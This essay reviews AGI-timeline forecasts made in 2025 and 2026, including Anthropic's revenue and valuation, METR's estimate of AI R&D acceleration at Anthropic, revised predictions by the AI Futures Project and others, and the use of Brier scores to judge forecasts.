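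The valuation forecast came true early. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion three months later, according to Mawson's *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line* (2026). OpenAI had raised money earlier in the year at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's latest target valuation for a private share sale was $1.25 trillion.

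Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was briefly in doubt, as Parekh put it slightly behind on 26 November, at about $1.2 trillion. A week later ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The share price had risen from about $82 to $122, which would bring the company's value to about $1.8 trillion on Parekh's apparent share count. The rest of the difference comes from how reporters count the shares. OpenAI's figure is only a valuation it hopes to get, so the size of the gap between the companies doesn't mean much.

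Wrigley's reasons have held up as well. One was Anthropic's focus on business customers. Pejic reports that the company now receives 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. EconoTimes adds that a typical existing customer spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. This fits Wrigley's view that users try agents, get hooked and hand over more work.

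He deserves more credit for the revenue forecast than for the valuation one. He hedged the valuation forecast with "It wouldn't surprise me," so he would not have been wrong if OpenAI had stayed ahead.

### Why revenue is weak evidence about AGI

A correct forecast supports a theory only if the result was more likely with the theory true than with it false. Good coding agents would sell well whether AGI was two years away or twenty. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. They think revenue would grow this fast 60% of the time if AGI were that close, and 40% of the time if it weren't. After seeing the revenue, their estimate should be:

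(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

That increase is real but small. Anthropic's valuation relative to OpenAI's is even weaker evidence, because a company can overtake its rival by winning the rival's customers.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives more weight to revenue. He argues that competition from open-source models is likely to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers, so if anything revenue understates its value. Revenue also pays for more computing power. He found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

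Todd points out that growth in total revenue speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. For example, suppose one company's revenue grows tenfold a year from $1 billion and another's grows threefold a year from $4 billion. Their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

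Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long without changing the whole economy. Three more years at that rate would take it from $68 billion to $68 trillion in 2029, more than half of what the world now produces in a year. Either growth slows sharply before then or AI becomes transformative, and the revenue so far is consistent with both.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried using revenue to predict when AI will automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to use how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. That measure is closer to the ability they want to predict, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

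### Other forecasts in late 2025

Wrigley wrote his essay when many specialists had been pushing back their AGI timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how quickly the mood then changed. Karpathy, for instance, called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

The AI Futures Project was among the forecasters who had moved their dates later. In April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In December it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old model had, mainly because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers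 than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was late 2029. Eli Lifland's was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085.

The model extends METR's time horizon trend to the length of task thought to match full automation, then adjusts for limits on computing power and for AI's help with research. The model's dates are compatible with Wrigley's view of Opus 4.5, which was about its usefulness to programmers.

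Wrigley also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how strange it was that "all of this is real". In the same interview, Sutskever estimated that AI that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. He thought current models generalised much worse than people and that making them bigger would not be enough. Wrigley echoes Sutskever's amazement but doesn't mention the estimate.

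Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He based this on persistent errors, diminishing returns from making models bigger, and his belief that AI needs other methods as well. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were right. He concluded that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" that year, while Wrigley thought Opus 4.5 had just made them reliable. They may have meant different things by "reliable".

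Marcus doesn't define AGI in that prediction, but his earlier bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is much easier to settle. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027.

Some people expected AGI much sooner. Aschenbrenner, whose word "unhobbling" Wrigley uses, wrote in 2024 that AGI, by which he meant models that could do an AI researcher's job, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He estimated the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and expected a similar increase by 2027. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher restated this prediction in testable terms and gave it about a 6% chance.

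### What changed in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on things they could measure was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in November, the group changed its forecasts by much more.

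In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They used the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

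Their main new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

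Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its old rate. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would raise the rate to 1.72. Speeding up progress 1.7 times is a bigger change than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments, and faster researchers soon have to wait for it.

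The result depends on how METR measures progress. When METR included other developers' models, it got an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.3 by the same calculation. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and isn't sure how far it carries over to other work. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI still could not make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

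METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is another sign of how fast AI was advancing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from this speed-up to a date. They got July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent improvement in models' research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and late 2027 by extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated.

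These dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Even under the group's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. The model may have been wrong, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to suspect the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

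Patel changed his mind the same month, partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. This isn't directly comparable with a forecast about AI researchers, since full automation covers far more kinds of work. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give much higher odds, 35% to 65%, for a similar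 level of ability a year sooner.

Much depends on whether AI's success in mathematics and coding will extend to other work. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests almost immediately, which gives a model plenty of clear feedback to learn from. Patel's comparison is a good one if AI research is mostly like this, but progress could be much slower if research depends more on judgment and slow, expensive experiments. Wrigley's hope that agents will spread from code to other computer work is uncertain for the same reason, though much less has to go right for it to come true.

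### Dates, enthusiasm and scoring

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Main basis | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrigley, December 2025 | More work by agents | No AGI date | Own use | Not discussed |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Medians of late 2029 and mid-2032 | Model using time horizons | Very worried |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI that learns as well as people, then surpasses them | 5 to 20 years | Judgment about current methods | Runs a company devoted to safe superintelligence |
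| Marcus, for 2026 | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | Limits of language models | Favours regulation |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 | METR's estimate and several models | Want a pause or a much slower pace |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Judgment in a debate | Co-founded a company that aims to automate all work |

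The people with the earliest dates in the table are also among the most alarmed. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI researcher of this kind. They also fear that China could steal the training recipe. Erdil expects full automation much later and has worked to bring it about.

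Aschenbrenner also expected AGI early, but he concluded that the United States should stay ahead of China, protect its AI secrets much better and eventually run the development of superintelligence as a government project.

A forecast with a clear event, a deadline and a probability can be scored. One common method, the Brier score, is:

(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The 6% forecast for powerful AI by early 2027 would score 0.004 if the event does not happen and 0.88 if it does. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One good or bad score can be luck, so judging a forecaster's skill requires averaging over many such predictions.

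Nobody can score Wrigley's expectation that 2026 would be "a big year for computer use", because he didn't specify a test, a pass mark or a probability. He could have given, for example, a 70% chance that by December 2026 an agent could complete nine out of ten ordinary tasks in a web browser without help.
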